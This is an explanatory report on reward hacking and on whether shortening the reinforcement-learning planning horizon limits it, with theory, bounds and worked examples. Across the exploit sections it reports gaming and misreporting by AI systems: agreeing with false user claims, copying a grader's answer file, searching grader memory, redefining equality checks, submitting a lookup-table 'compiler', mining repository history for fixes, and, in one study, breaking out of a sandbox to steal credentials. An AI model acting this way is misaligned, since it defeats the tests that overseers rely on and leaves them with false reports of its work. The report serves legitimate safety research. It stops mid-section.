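# Shortening the planning horizon to limit exploitation of flawed reward models

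## What a planning horizon is and how a reward model gets exploited

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Developers of language models use it to make answers more helpful, to improve mathematics and code, and to train agents that use tools over many steps. If the reward doesn't accurately reflect what the developers want, a model can learn to earn high reward without doing the intended task. One proposed safeguard is to limit how far into the future rewards count during training, so that a plan whose reward comes many steps later gains the model little or nothing.

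### States, actions and returns

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the basic terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the situation the system acts in, here the current temperature. The action is its choice to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 on every step when the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and is the part that training changes. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

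Heating a cold room pays off late. At 60°F, a single step of heating leaves the room outside the target band, so the immediate reward is 0 whether the heater is on or off. Turning it on makes sense only in view of rewards several steps away. Reinforcement learning therefore judges an action by its return, which is the sum of all rewards from that point on, with later rewards scaled down:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

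Here Gₜ is the return from step t, each R is the reward at one step, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the system keeps following its current policy. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full. This works when episodes end, but the sum can grow without limit in a task that never ends, so designers of such tasks set γ below 1.

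### How the discount factor sets the horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ², γ³ and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the usual measure of the optimization horizon H, which is the number of future steps whose rewards influence the training of the current action.

| γ | H = 1/(1−γ) | Weight of a reward 10 steps later | Weight of a reward 100 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
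| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 | 1 |

H is a rule of thumb, since rewards H or more steps away still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away carries more than a third of its full weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* also uses a stricter measure, the number of steps after which only half of the total weight remains. For γ = 0.95, this measure gives between 13 and 14 steps, while H is 20, so the paper puts the limit of planning at roughly 10 to 20 steps.

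Discounting shrinks distant rewards gradually, so an agent may still prefer a large distant reward to a small immediate one. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between 10 points now and 200 points four steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.4, the later reward is worth about 5 points now, so the agent takes the 10. At γ = 0.5 it is worth 12.5, so the agent waits for the 200.

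The paper's other example shows that a shorter horizon does not always make the agent more cautious. One branch again gives a reward of 10 immediately. The other gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a total of zero. At γ = 0.9, the second branch has a discounted value of 4.5, so the agent avoids it. At γ = 0.5, its value rises to 12.5 because the gain counts at half weight and the loss at only a quarter, so the agent chooses it. At γ = 0.2, the agent avoids it again.

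### Where the reward comes from and why it is wrong in places

A programmer can write down the reward for winning a game of chess. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers learn one from comparisons. A person, or another AI model, sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better. The reward model is a function fitted to many such choices. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. The standard fit, called the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

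probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, each is predicted to win half the time. If answer A leads by 1 point, it is predicted to win 73% of the time, and if it leads by 3 points, 95%. Fitting adjusts the scores until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Developers then train the model they want to improve so that it produces answers with high scores.

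The score is a proxy reward, the quantity that training optimises. The true reward measures what the designers wanted. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, recall a well-known example of the gap between them. An agent in a boat-racing game earned points for collecting items as well as for winning, so it circled a small area, repeatedly collecting the same items, and never finished the race. This is reward hacking, behaviour that earns high proxy reward but that the designers would reject if they understood it.

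The true reward for a language model can't be measured directly, so researchers approximate it with a better judge than the one used in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model graded answers against a checklist during training. Three stronger models from different families then graded the same answers against the same checklist, and their unanimous verdict served as the reference. Any gap between the two grades comes from the weaker grader, but the comparison can't reveal faults in the checklist itself because both sides use it.

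Some errors in reward models come directly from the comparisons used to train them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that longer answers are over-represented among those that raters choose, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Developers have tried to remove this bias, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the state of the art. The oldest still favoured long answers, while several newer ones were overcorrected and tended to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also penalised honest hedging. When a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The largest errors involved agreement with the user. On questions that a reward model otherwise got right, adding a wrong suggestion from the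 user led it to favour the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

Occasional errors in a reward model can matter even when most of its scores are sensible, because training does not sample those scores evenly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from the original model. The objective's ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

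Suppose a model flatters the user in 1 answer out of 100, and the reward model scores flattery one point above everything else. The share of flattering answers rises to just under 3% at β = 1, 60% at β = 5, and above 99% at β = 10. With enough optimization pressure, a small, consistent error in the scores is sufficient to produce this exploit, even if no one designed it and the model has no intention to deceive.

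Reward models commonly score some wrong answers above correct ones. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which the user states a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then applied a simple form of optimisation, drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers amplified whatever the reward model favoured, so sycophancy, the habit of endorsing what the user already believes, increased on the prompts where the scores leaned towards agreement and decreased on the rest.

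Training also moves a model towards outputs that the reward model scores less reliably. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how high scores accompany real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then shifts the model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. Training has reached overoptimisation when proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports this as rising scores alongside a falling win rate against the starting model.

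*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) divides a reward model's errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones according to their effect on the growth of true reward during training. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to how exploitable a reward model is. Exploitability depends on whether an error raises the score of something the model being trained can learn to do.

### Exploits of one step and of several

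The distinction between single-step and multi-step exploits is central to the case for short horizons in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). In a single-step exploit, one undesired action earns high reward. In a multi-step exploit, the model follows an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone.

Sycophancy is a common example of exploitation in a single step. For example, a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the assistant agrees, and the reward model scores the agreement highly. The assistant gets the reward for the same action that contains the error, so the reward counts in full even with a discount factor of γ = 0.

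A coding agent that first writes tests for a program and then writes the program can learn a multi-step exploit. The agent earns reward for correct tests, whether easy or thorough, and later for code that passes them. It can write tests that all expect the same output, and then a program that always prints that output. The exploit needs both steps, because easy tests earn nothing extra on their own and the useless program would fail thorough tests. Suppose correct tests earn 1 point, code that passes them earns another, and the agent's code always passes easy tests but passes thorough tests half the time. With γ = 1, writing easy tests has a return of 2 and writing thorough tests a return of 1.5, so training favours the easy ones. With γ = 0, both choices have a return of 1, so the agent has no incentive to prepare the exploit.

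All of this depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step where a reward arrives or where the environment responds with something the model can react to. For a language model, Yang and colleagues treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual practice of treating the whole response as one action, with one score at the end and no discounting (γ = 1). Under that definition, a fault spread across a thousand tokens of one answer is still a single-step exploit.

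### Three quantities called "horizon"

The word "horizon" has at least three uses in this literature, and a remedy for one can easily pass for a remedy for another.

The optimization horizon is the quantity H above. Task length is how many steps or how much work a job takes. Farquhar and colleagues mean task length when they warn that longer "task horizons" make oversight harder. Training duration is the number of updates made to optimize the reward. Fu and colleagues mean training duration when they call reward hacking unavoidable under sufficiently long "training horizons".

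A developer could train a coding agent on jobs of 200 tool calls, with γ = 0.9, for 5,000 updates. The task length is then 200 calls, the optimization horizon is 10 calls, and the training duration is 5,000 updates. Each can change independently. Stopping training early, a common defence against overoptimization, reduces only the duration. A short optimization horizon also doesn't restrict a model to short tasks. Farquhar and colleagues note that language models trained only to predict the next token still write coherent paragraphs.

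This report concerns only the optimization horizon, which can be shortened in three ways. Lowering the discount factor γ makes the weight of a reward shrink faster with delay. Truncation adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps, H, and ignores later ones. Optimizing over a smaller unit, such as one response, turn or episode, prevents rewards earned outside that unit from affecting the training of actions inside it. The extreme case is myopic training (γ = 0 and H = 1), where each action is trained only on its own immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues combine myopic training with an overseer's judgment, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later.

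Shortening the horizon rules out good plans along with bad ones. In a 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. The reward in Go is exact, so looking far ahead could only help. In the gridworld experiments of Samiei and colleagues, horizons of 16 to 32 steps worked best for gathering scattered items, while 128 steps worked best for a task with a large, distant prize that expired after a time limit. A developer with an imperfect reward has to work out whether discounting, truncation or a smaller unit reduces exploitation, and how much useful foresight the model loses.

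## Finding how many steps the exploit needs

As a rule, a shorter horizon can remove an exploit and preserve useful work only if the exploit takes longer to earn reward than the work does. Before choosing a discount factor, a developer therefore has to compare how long the exploit takes to earn reward with how long the slowest legitimate work the model should still learn takes. An exploit can need several steps and still earn reward sooner than legitimate work.

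### Comparing the exploit with legitimate work

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for routine honest work. In some tasks it can prepare an exploit instead, earning nothing for five steps (times 0 to 4) and then 12 points at time 5. Routine work over the same six steps has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁵, which equals (1−γ⁶)/(1−γ). The exploit has a return of 12γ⁵, so training favours it when

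12γ⁵ > (1−γ⁶)/(1−γ)

This holds for any γ above about 0.78.

In other tasks, the same agent can take on a legitimate long project, such as reorganising a program to make later changes easy. The project earns nothing at times 0 to 9 and 30 points at time 10. By the same calculation, it beats eleven steps of routine work only when γ is above about 0.84.

| γ | Routine work, times 0–5 | Exploit, 12 points at time 5 | Routine work, times 0–10 | Project, 30 points at time 10 |
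|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.94 | 2.02 | 3.27 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 3.69 | 3.93 | 4.57 | 3.22 |
| 0.9 | 4.69 | 7.09 | 6.86 | 10.46 |
| 1 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 30 |

No value of γ removes the exploit while keeping the project. The agent learns both when γ is above 0.84 and neither when it is below 0.78. Between these values, for example at γ = 0.8, it learns only the exploit, which is the worst result. A developer who lowers γ gradually will therefore lose the useful work before the exploit disappears.

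If the payoffs are swapped, so that the project pays 12 points at time 5 and the exploit pays 30 at time 10, any γ between 0.78 and 0.84 keeps the project and removes the exploit. This range is narrow, equivalent to an optimization horizon H between roughly 4.6 and 6.3 steps, and it depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their timing. If the exploit paid 50 points instead of 30, no γ would do both. In the original arrangement, a project worth 100 points instead of 30 would beat routine work at any γ above about 0.71, so some values of γ would keep the project and remove the exploit even though the exploit pays sooner.

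Farquhar and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small simulated world, where they limited planning to a fixed number of steps. The agent's job is to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera with another box can keep scoring. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, so that the exploit took two or three boxes instead of one, they could allow a longer horizon and still avoid the exploit. Enlarging the whole grid lengthened both the exploit and the intended task, so the agent needed a longer horizon to do its job, and the overall results barely changed. The researchers add that developers won't know an exploit's length in advance and will have to estimate it conservatively.

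Some exploits take far fewer steps than the honest route. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that require a series of tool calls. One task asks the agent to extract matching records from a 50 MB log, which takes about eight calls if done honestly. In one run, OpenAI's o3 took two calls to list the folder, notice a file of the grader's precomputed answers, and copy them.

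If both routes earn the same reward on completion, they are worth the same without discounting. Discounting favors the exploit because its reward arrives six calls sooner. The exploit is worth 1.9 times as much as the honest route at γ = 0.9 and 64 times as much at γ = 0.5, so a shorter horizon strengthens the incentive to cheat in this case.

Cheating can become more attractive when the honest solution takes more steps, even if γ stays the same. Thaman also built harder versions of the tasks with the same available exploits. The median honest solution lengthened from 12 calls to 23, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3.

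### Why task length does not settle the question

Reward hacking gets worse on long tasks, which might seem like a reason to use short horizons. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement. It gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests that check each feature separately. Held-out tests combine the same features, for example in a database query that joins two tables, groups the result and filters it. The gap between the two pass rates measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality.

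Almost every agent came close to a perfect visible score. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, the fit has an R² of 0.21, so code size leaves most of the variation unexplained.

These results concern task length. Zhao and colleagues only ran models that were already trained, so the optimization horizon never varied. An exploit can pay off in one step or take twenty, regardless of the program's size.

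Thinner testing is a more likely explanation for the trend. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, and the long tasks average 54 for 45,600. Coverage falls from about ten tests per thousand lines to about one, while features can interact in more ways. Changing γ adds no tests, so it would not correct this. Programming language may also contribute, since most of the short tasks use Python and all the long ones use C or Go.

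The most common failure in *SpecBench* suggests that a shorter horizon could even do harm. On the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query and never built the shared structure that would let the types work together. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. In training, each separate piece could earn reward as soon as its own tests passed. A shared structure takes effort early and earns reward later, if at all, so discounting would favour the separate pieces.

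Some of the gap also reflects how hard the tasks are. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and hardly moved on several others. They conclude that some combinations are hard to implement, which changing the incentives would not fix.

Thaman's benchmark has a similar complication. It links tasks into chains of up to seven. Exploit rates stay low for chains of one or two tasks, rise moderately at three and four, and jump at five. The fifth task is also the first that the grader checks against data hidden from the agent. Thaman attributes the jump to this change, since the agent can no longer confirm that its honest work is correct.

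### Documented exploits of one step and of several

Researchers usually classify exploits by what the agent tampers with or looks up. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, lists behaviours such as retrieving a ready-made patch, altering the expected outputs of tests and searching a project's history for the fix. These labels don't show how many steps an exploit needs. In the cases below, a step is a chat response, a submitted program or a tool call, depending on where the agent receives the reward or feedback.

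From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, which is a clear case of a single-step exploit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to favour outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over others for the same task. As with sycophancy, myopic training would have reinforced the habit too. Changing the discount factor also would not affect the feedback loop OpenAI describes, in which outputs with the habit became training data for further models.

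A submitted program can also contain an entire exploit. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a task in which o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. Its program searched the running grader's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer and disabled the mechanism that made the timing accurate. In another run, o3 redefined the equality test so that any comparison with its output returned true. If submitting a program counts as one step, both exploits take a single step, however elaborate the code. The same is true of a shortcut that Farquhar and colleagues point out in their test-writing task. A model can skip the easy tests, wait until its second turn and write a program that recognises each expected test and prints the stored answer.

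The most extreme exploit in *SpecBench* could take one step or several, depending on what counts as a step. On the C compiler task, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The "compiler" it submitted only looked up the stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. This exploit takes one step if a step is a complete program, but if a step is a tool call, the agent may need several to generate the answers, store them and write the lookup code, with no reward until the end.

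The evidence for multi-step exploits comes mostly from agents. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Such a submission need not score well itself, because its benefit comes from how a later submission can use the tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures.

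Exploits can also take many more steps. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other systems to obtain an answer key. The researchers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current episode. Limiting optimization to one episode, a common choice, would therefore not remove this incentive. The horizon would have to end within the episode, before the model is rewarded for the stolen answers.

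#### Searching a project's history for the answer

The most widely reported multi-step exploit involves repositories, which store a project's code and its history. Developers often build training tasks by restoring a real project to its state before a bug was fixed. If the later history remains in the repository, the agent can find the fix and copy it.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed that history, cut off the network and gave recent models 20 hard tasks from three large projects. Nearly every model still looked for the fix. Agents typically began with honest work and started searching when it stalled. They searched other branches, then the repository's raw storage, then the rest of the file system. Gui attributes the behaviour to earlier training in environments that leaked the answer.

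Reports from developers make this explanation plausible. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes models looking up future fixes to earn reward during reinforcement learning, in environments that still contained those fixes. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes new forms of cheating that emerged in later stages of training, including attempts to reconnect the project to GitHub or download its history again. The developers then blocked any tool call that combined a repository link with a network-access command, and their manual inspection afterwards found that reward hacking had effectively disappeared. The exploit took several steps, but every route they saw included a recognisable call of this kind.

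These reports are stronger evidence because they describe training. Most of the other agent cases come from tests of finished models. As METR notes, a model receives no reward for its score on such a test, so cheating there is only indirect evidence of what training rewarded.

An exploit may also take fewer steps than honest work. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) observes that a shortcut is often a single command among many turns. *BenchShield* (2026), which found reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent runs, reports that agents do legitimate work before they cheat. The exploit therefore begins at the first action it needs, and counting the whole run overstates its length.

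If the reward arrives only when the agent finishes, an agent that finds a fix in three commands earns it sooner than one that spends thirty more steps debugging. On the hard tasks where Gui saw most of the searching, debugging may never earn the reward, and lowering γ doesn't make it more likely to succeed. This exploit takes several steps but still fails the comparison at the start of this section.

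### Testing whether the exploit needs its earlier steps

Reading the transcript is a natural first check, but models don't always reveal what they are doing. Thaman found no explicit rationale in 28% of exploits by models with visible reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a harder case, in which the model hides the exploit behind plausible but fabricated reasoning. Changing individual steps and checking how the reward changes is more reliable.

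The simplest test is to compare the immediate rewards of an undesired action and an honest alternative in the same situation. If the undesired action scores higher, the exploit needs only one step and would persist even at γ = 0. OpenAI essentially ran this test when it compared outputs with and without goblins.

If no single action earns the extra reward, the developer can remove steps one at a time. Thaman describes a task that requires an agent to train and evaluate a statistical model. The checker only confirmed that a model file and a report with three numbers existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, read the checker, made up the numbers and supplied an empty model file. The submission fails if either file is missing, so the exploit takes at least two steps if the agent writes the files in separate calls, but a single command could write both. Both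 versions are quicker than the honest route, which has five stages.

Removing a step shows whether the exploit needs it only if the agent then generates the later steps afresh. Suppose an agent finds a fix in the project's history and submits it. Replaying the submission without the search would still earn full reward, because the text already contains the fix, and the exploit would wrongly appear to need one step. If the agent instead has to continue from a state in which it never saw the fix, the reward should drop. The replay does show that copying the fix earns reward immediately once the agent has seen it. Myopic training would therefore remove the incentive to search but would still reward copying a fix that the agent came across by chance, for instance while reading the project's history for legitimate reasons.

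Another test keeps the early steps and hands the later ones to a frozen policy, a copy of the model or a separate model that training does not change. Farquhar and colleagues used this method in a task where a model summarises loan applications and then decides on them. They measure the share of the reward that depends on the trained model finishing the job itself:

learned decision advantage = (reward with the trained model − reward with the frozen model) / reward with the trained model

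If the trained model earns 0.8 on its own and 0.4 when the frozen model takes over, the advantage is 50%. In an exploit, a large advantage suggests that the early and late steps have adapted to each other, for example through a code that only the trained model can read. It isn't proof, because training may just have made the model legitimately better at the later steps. A model trained myopically on the same task is a useful comparison.

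A short horizon can still help when the advantage is small, because the early steps may set up a reward that any competent model would collect later. Farquhar and colleagues call this a single-step exploit because it needs little coordination, but the reward still arrives after a delay, so discounting weakens the incentive to set it up. The choice of γ depends on this delay, which the frozen policy doesn't measure because it tests only for coordination.

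To choose γ, the developer needs to measure how many steps separate the exploit's first necessary action from its reward, and how large that reward is. The developer also needs the same figures for the slowest legitimate work. It is safer to base γ on the fastest version of the exploit that anyone has observed, and to repeat the measurement during training, because agents may later find a shorter route. The agents in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next* report found new routes in later stages.

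## What the theorems predict about horizon and error

A developer can compare an exploit with honest work step by step only after someone has found the exploit. For undiscovered exploits, the developer would want a general guarantee that a shorter horizon loses less when the reward may be wrong. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) came close to this by proving that an agent planning with estimates from limited data can do better by looking less far ahead. Their argument is convincing for errors caused by too little data, but it carries over poorly to a reward that is wrong in itself. A simple bound for that case favors a longer horizon.

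### Judging with one discount factor and planning with another

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical description of a task. An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and dynamics (the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action). In this literature, a "model" is an agent's estimate of the rewards and dynamics, and it need not be a neural network.

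Jiang and colleagues distinguish two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, belongs to the task and sets how much later rewards matter. The guidance discount factor, γ, is a setting of the planning algorithm and can be lower. The agent uses γ to compute the best policy for its estimated model, then follows that policy in the real environment. The planning loss is the largest gap, over all starting states, between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the agent's policy, with both values measured in the real environment under γ_eval.

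Lowering γ can improve the policy when the model is estimated, whereas with an exact model it could only save computing time. Theorem 1 of the paper gives the reason by counting the policies that are optimal under at least one possible version of the dynamics, with the states, actions and rewards held fixed. This set never shrinks as γ rises. At γ = 0 it contains only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties). For γ close enough to 1, it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided the highest available reward is not the same in every state. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies.

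The proof that the set keeps growing works by slowing the environment down. Any policy that is optimal at γ = 0.5 is also optimal at γ = 0.9 if the dynamics are changed so that nothing happens on 89% of steps. The longer horizon then covers no more events than the shorter one did, so the agent faces the same choice.

Having more candidate policies increases the risk of overfitting, just as having more adjustable parameters does when fitting a curve. An agent that picks the best-looking of several hundred policies from a handful of observations will often pick one that looks good by luck. At γ = 0 there is only one candidate policy, so errors in the estimated dynamics can't mislead the agent. In simulations, Jiang and colleagues found that as γ rose, the chosen policy kept improving on the estimated model, while its performance in the real environment improved and then got worse, which is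 the usual sign of overfitting.

### The two-term bound

Theorem 2 turns this into a limit on the planning loss. It assumes that the agent knows the rewards exactly and estimates the dynamics from n observations of each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − p,

planning loss ≤ Rmax · (γ_eval − γ) / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2 · Rmax / (1−γ)²) · √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/p) / 2n )

Here Rmax is the largest possible reward on one step and |Π| is the number of possibly optimal policies from Theorem 1. The formula is easier to read in terms of horizons. With H = 1/(1−γ), H_eval = 1/(1−γ_eval), and c for the whole square root, it becomes

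planning loss ≤ Rmax · (H_eval − H) + 2 · Rmax · c · H²

The term with H_eval − H is the loss from planning too short, and it falls to zero as the planning horizon approaches the true one. The term with c is the loss from relying on estimates, and it grows with the square of the horizon. If c stays fixed as H changes, the sum is smallest at H = 1/(4c), so halving the sampling error doubles the best horizon.

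If γ_eval = 0.99 (so H_eval = 100), Rmax = 1 and c = 0.0125, the best horizon is 20 steps, or γ = 0.95. Shortsightedness contributes 80 to the bound and sampling error contributes 10, for a total of 90. At the full horizon of 100 steps, the sampling term alone would be 250.

A guarantee of 90 is very weak, however, because with rewards between 0 and 1 and H_eval = 100, no policy can lose more than 100. Even this guarantee requires a lot of data. For a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, p = 0.05, and all 1,024 policies counted, c = 0.0125 requires about 44,000 observations of every action in every state. With 25 observations each, the bound is smallest at γ = 0, where it limits the loss to 99.7. Treating c as fixed is also a simplification because |Π| grows with γ, and accounting for this makes the best horizon under the bound somewhat shorter still.

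So the formula can't supply a value of γ for a real task, but it does predict that with too little data, the best planning horizon is shorter than the true one and lengthens as data accumulates.

### What the experiments found

Simulation results matched the predicted direction. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and set γ_eval to 0.99. Every action led to one of five possible next states. Average rewards were between 0 and 1, and each observed reward included a little noise. For each problem, they drew 1,000 datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories, each consisting of 10 random actions. They estimated both the rewards and the dynamics from each dataset, planned with eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and recorded which value produced the plan with the smallest loss in the real environment.

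The best γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual problem. Even with 50 trajectories, the average stayed below 0.65, far lower than the true 0.99. That is a horizon of less than three steps in a task whose true horizon is 100. In the one problem the paper plots in detail, the average loss across states stayed below about 5 at every γ, compared with the 90 or more that the bound allows. In random problems of this kind, a bad move rarely has lasting consequences. A three-step horizon would presumably do much more harm in a coding task where an early design decision shapes everything after it.

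The same pattern appeared when the environment was too large to plan in exactly. In RockSample, a standard test problem for planning under uncertainty, the researchers gave a search algorithm an accurate simulator and limited the number of simulated runs it could make before each move. An intermediate search depth always scored highest, and the best depth increased as the number of runs rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

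They also tested cross-validation as a practical way to choose γ, planning with part of the data and evaluating the resulting policy on the rest. Over 10,000 random problems, this performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every dataset size, while each fixed value did badly at some size. They warn that small validation sets can bias the estimate, for instance by making the environment look less random than it is and making a myopic policy look better than it is.

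Language-model agents show a comparable trade-off when they learn by imitation. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to copy a stronger model's command-line work, keeping only the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each example. The resulting agents solved 24, 25, 29 and 26 tasks, respectively, at least once in eight attempts. Agents trained on the shortest examples stopped too early, and those trained on the longest kept working longer than necessary. The explanation, which resembles the 2015 bound, is that longer examples teach later stages of the work, but those stages vary so much that the model learns them poorly from limited data.

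When Dang and colleagues kept the 16,000-token limit but trained on selected long examples, successful attempts rose from 110 to 126, above the 111 achieved with the 12,000-token limit. Better data removed the advantage of the shorter examples, as the theory would predict. This training used no reward, so the result is evidence about learning from limited examples and not about reward hacking.

### When the dynamics are known and the reward is wrong

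The quadratic term in Theorem 2 comes from errors in the dynamics, which are often absent when a developer is worried about reward hacking. When a language model adds a token, the next state is the existing text plus that token. A coding agent that trains by running real commands gets real results back. The learned component is the reward model, so the relevant case has known dynamics and a wrong reward.

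Suppose that on every step the reward model's score differs from the true reward by at most ε. Under discount factor γ, the weights on all steps add up to H, so the predicted value of any policy is wrong by at most εH. Training picks the policy with the highest predicted value. At worst, the scores undervalue the truly best policy by εH and overvalue the chosen one by εH, so the chosen policy is at most 2εH worse. That comparison still uses γ. Judging both policies by γ_eval brings back the rewards that γ had discounted away, which adds at most Rmax(H_eval − H). Together,

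planning loss ≤ Rmax · (H_eval − H) + 2εH

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same inequality as a step towards a result about learning from demonstrations. The consequences for reward models described below are inferred from that inequality, not proved in the paper.

The bound is linear in H with slope 2ε − Rmax. The slope is negative when ε is below half of Rmax, so the longest horizon then has the best guarantee. The table compares the two bounds for Rmax = 1 and H_eval = 100.

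| γ | H | Estimated dynamics, c = 0.0125 | Wrong reward, ε = 0.05 | Wrong reward, ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 93 | 91 | 102 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 90 | 82 | 104 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 113 | 55 | 110 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 250 | 10 | 120 |

If the rewards are never wrong by more than 0.05, planning over the full 100 steps can lose at most 10. Cutting the horizon to 10 steps raises that limit to 91, because it reduces the possible loss from reward error by 9 but adds a possible loss of 90 from shortsighted planning.

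The bound shrinks with the horizon only when ε exceeds half of Rmax, which means the reward model is very bad. Even a model that carried no information and scored every action 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. When ε is this large, the bound also exceeds 100 at every horizon, as the last column shows, although no policy can lose more than 100. The inequality therefore never gives a meaningful guarantee that favours a shorter horizon.

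The difference between H and H² has a simple cause. A wrong reward misjudges one step. A wrong transition puts the agent in a state it didn't expect, so it misjudges everything that follows, and this can happen again at each later step. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, work this out for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The predicted value of a first action can be wrong by up to

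H · ε_reward + ½ · H · (H−1) · Rmax · ε_dynamics

where ε_dynamics limits how far the predicted probabilities of the next state can be from the true ones. If both errors are 0.01 and Rmax is 1, then over 10 steps the reward error contributes 0.1 and the dynamics error 0.45. Over 100 steps they contribute 1 and 49.5. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds the same linear and quadratic growth for agents that plan with a learned simulator. An agent trained inside such a simulator does have a reason to keep its plans short, whatever the quality of its reward.

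#### What a worst-case bound leaves open

These are upper limits on the loss, so a higher limit doesn't necessarily mean a higher loss. Two small examples show that the same kind of bound can relate to the actual loss in different ways.

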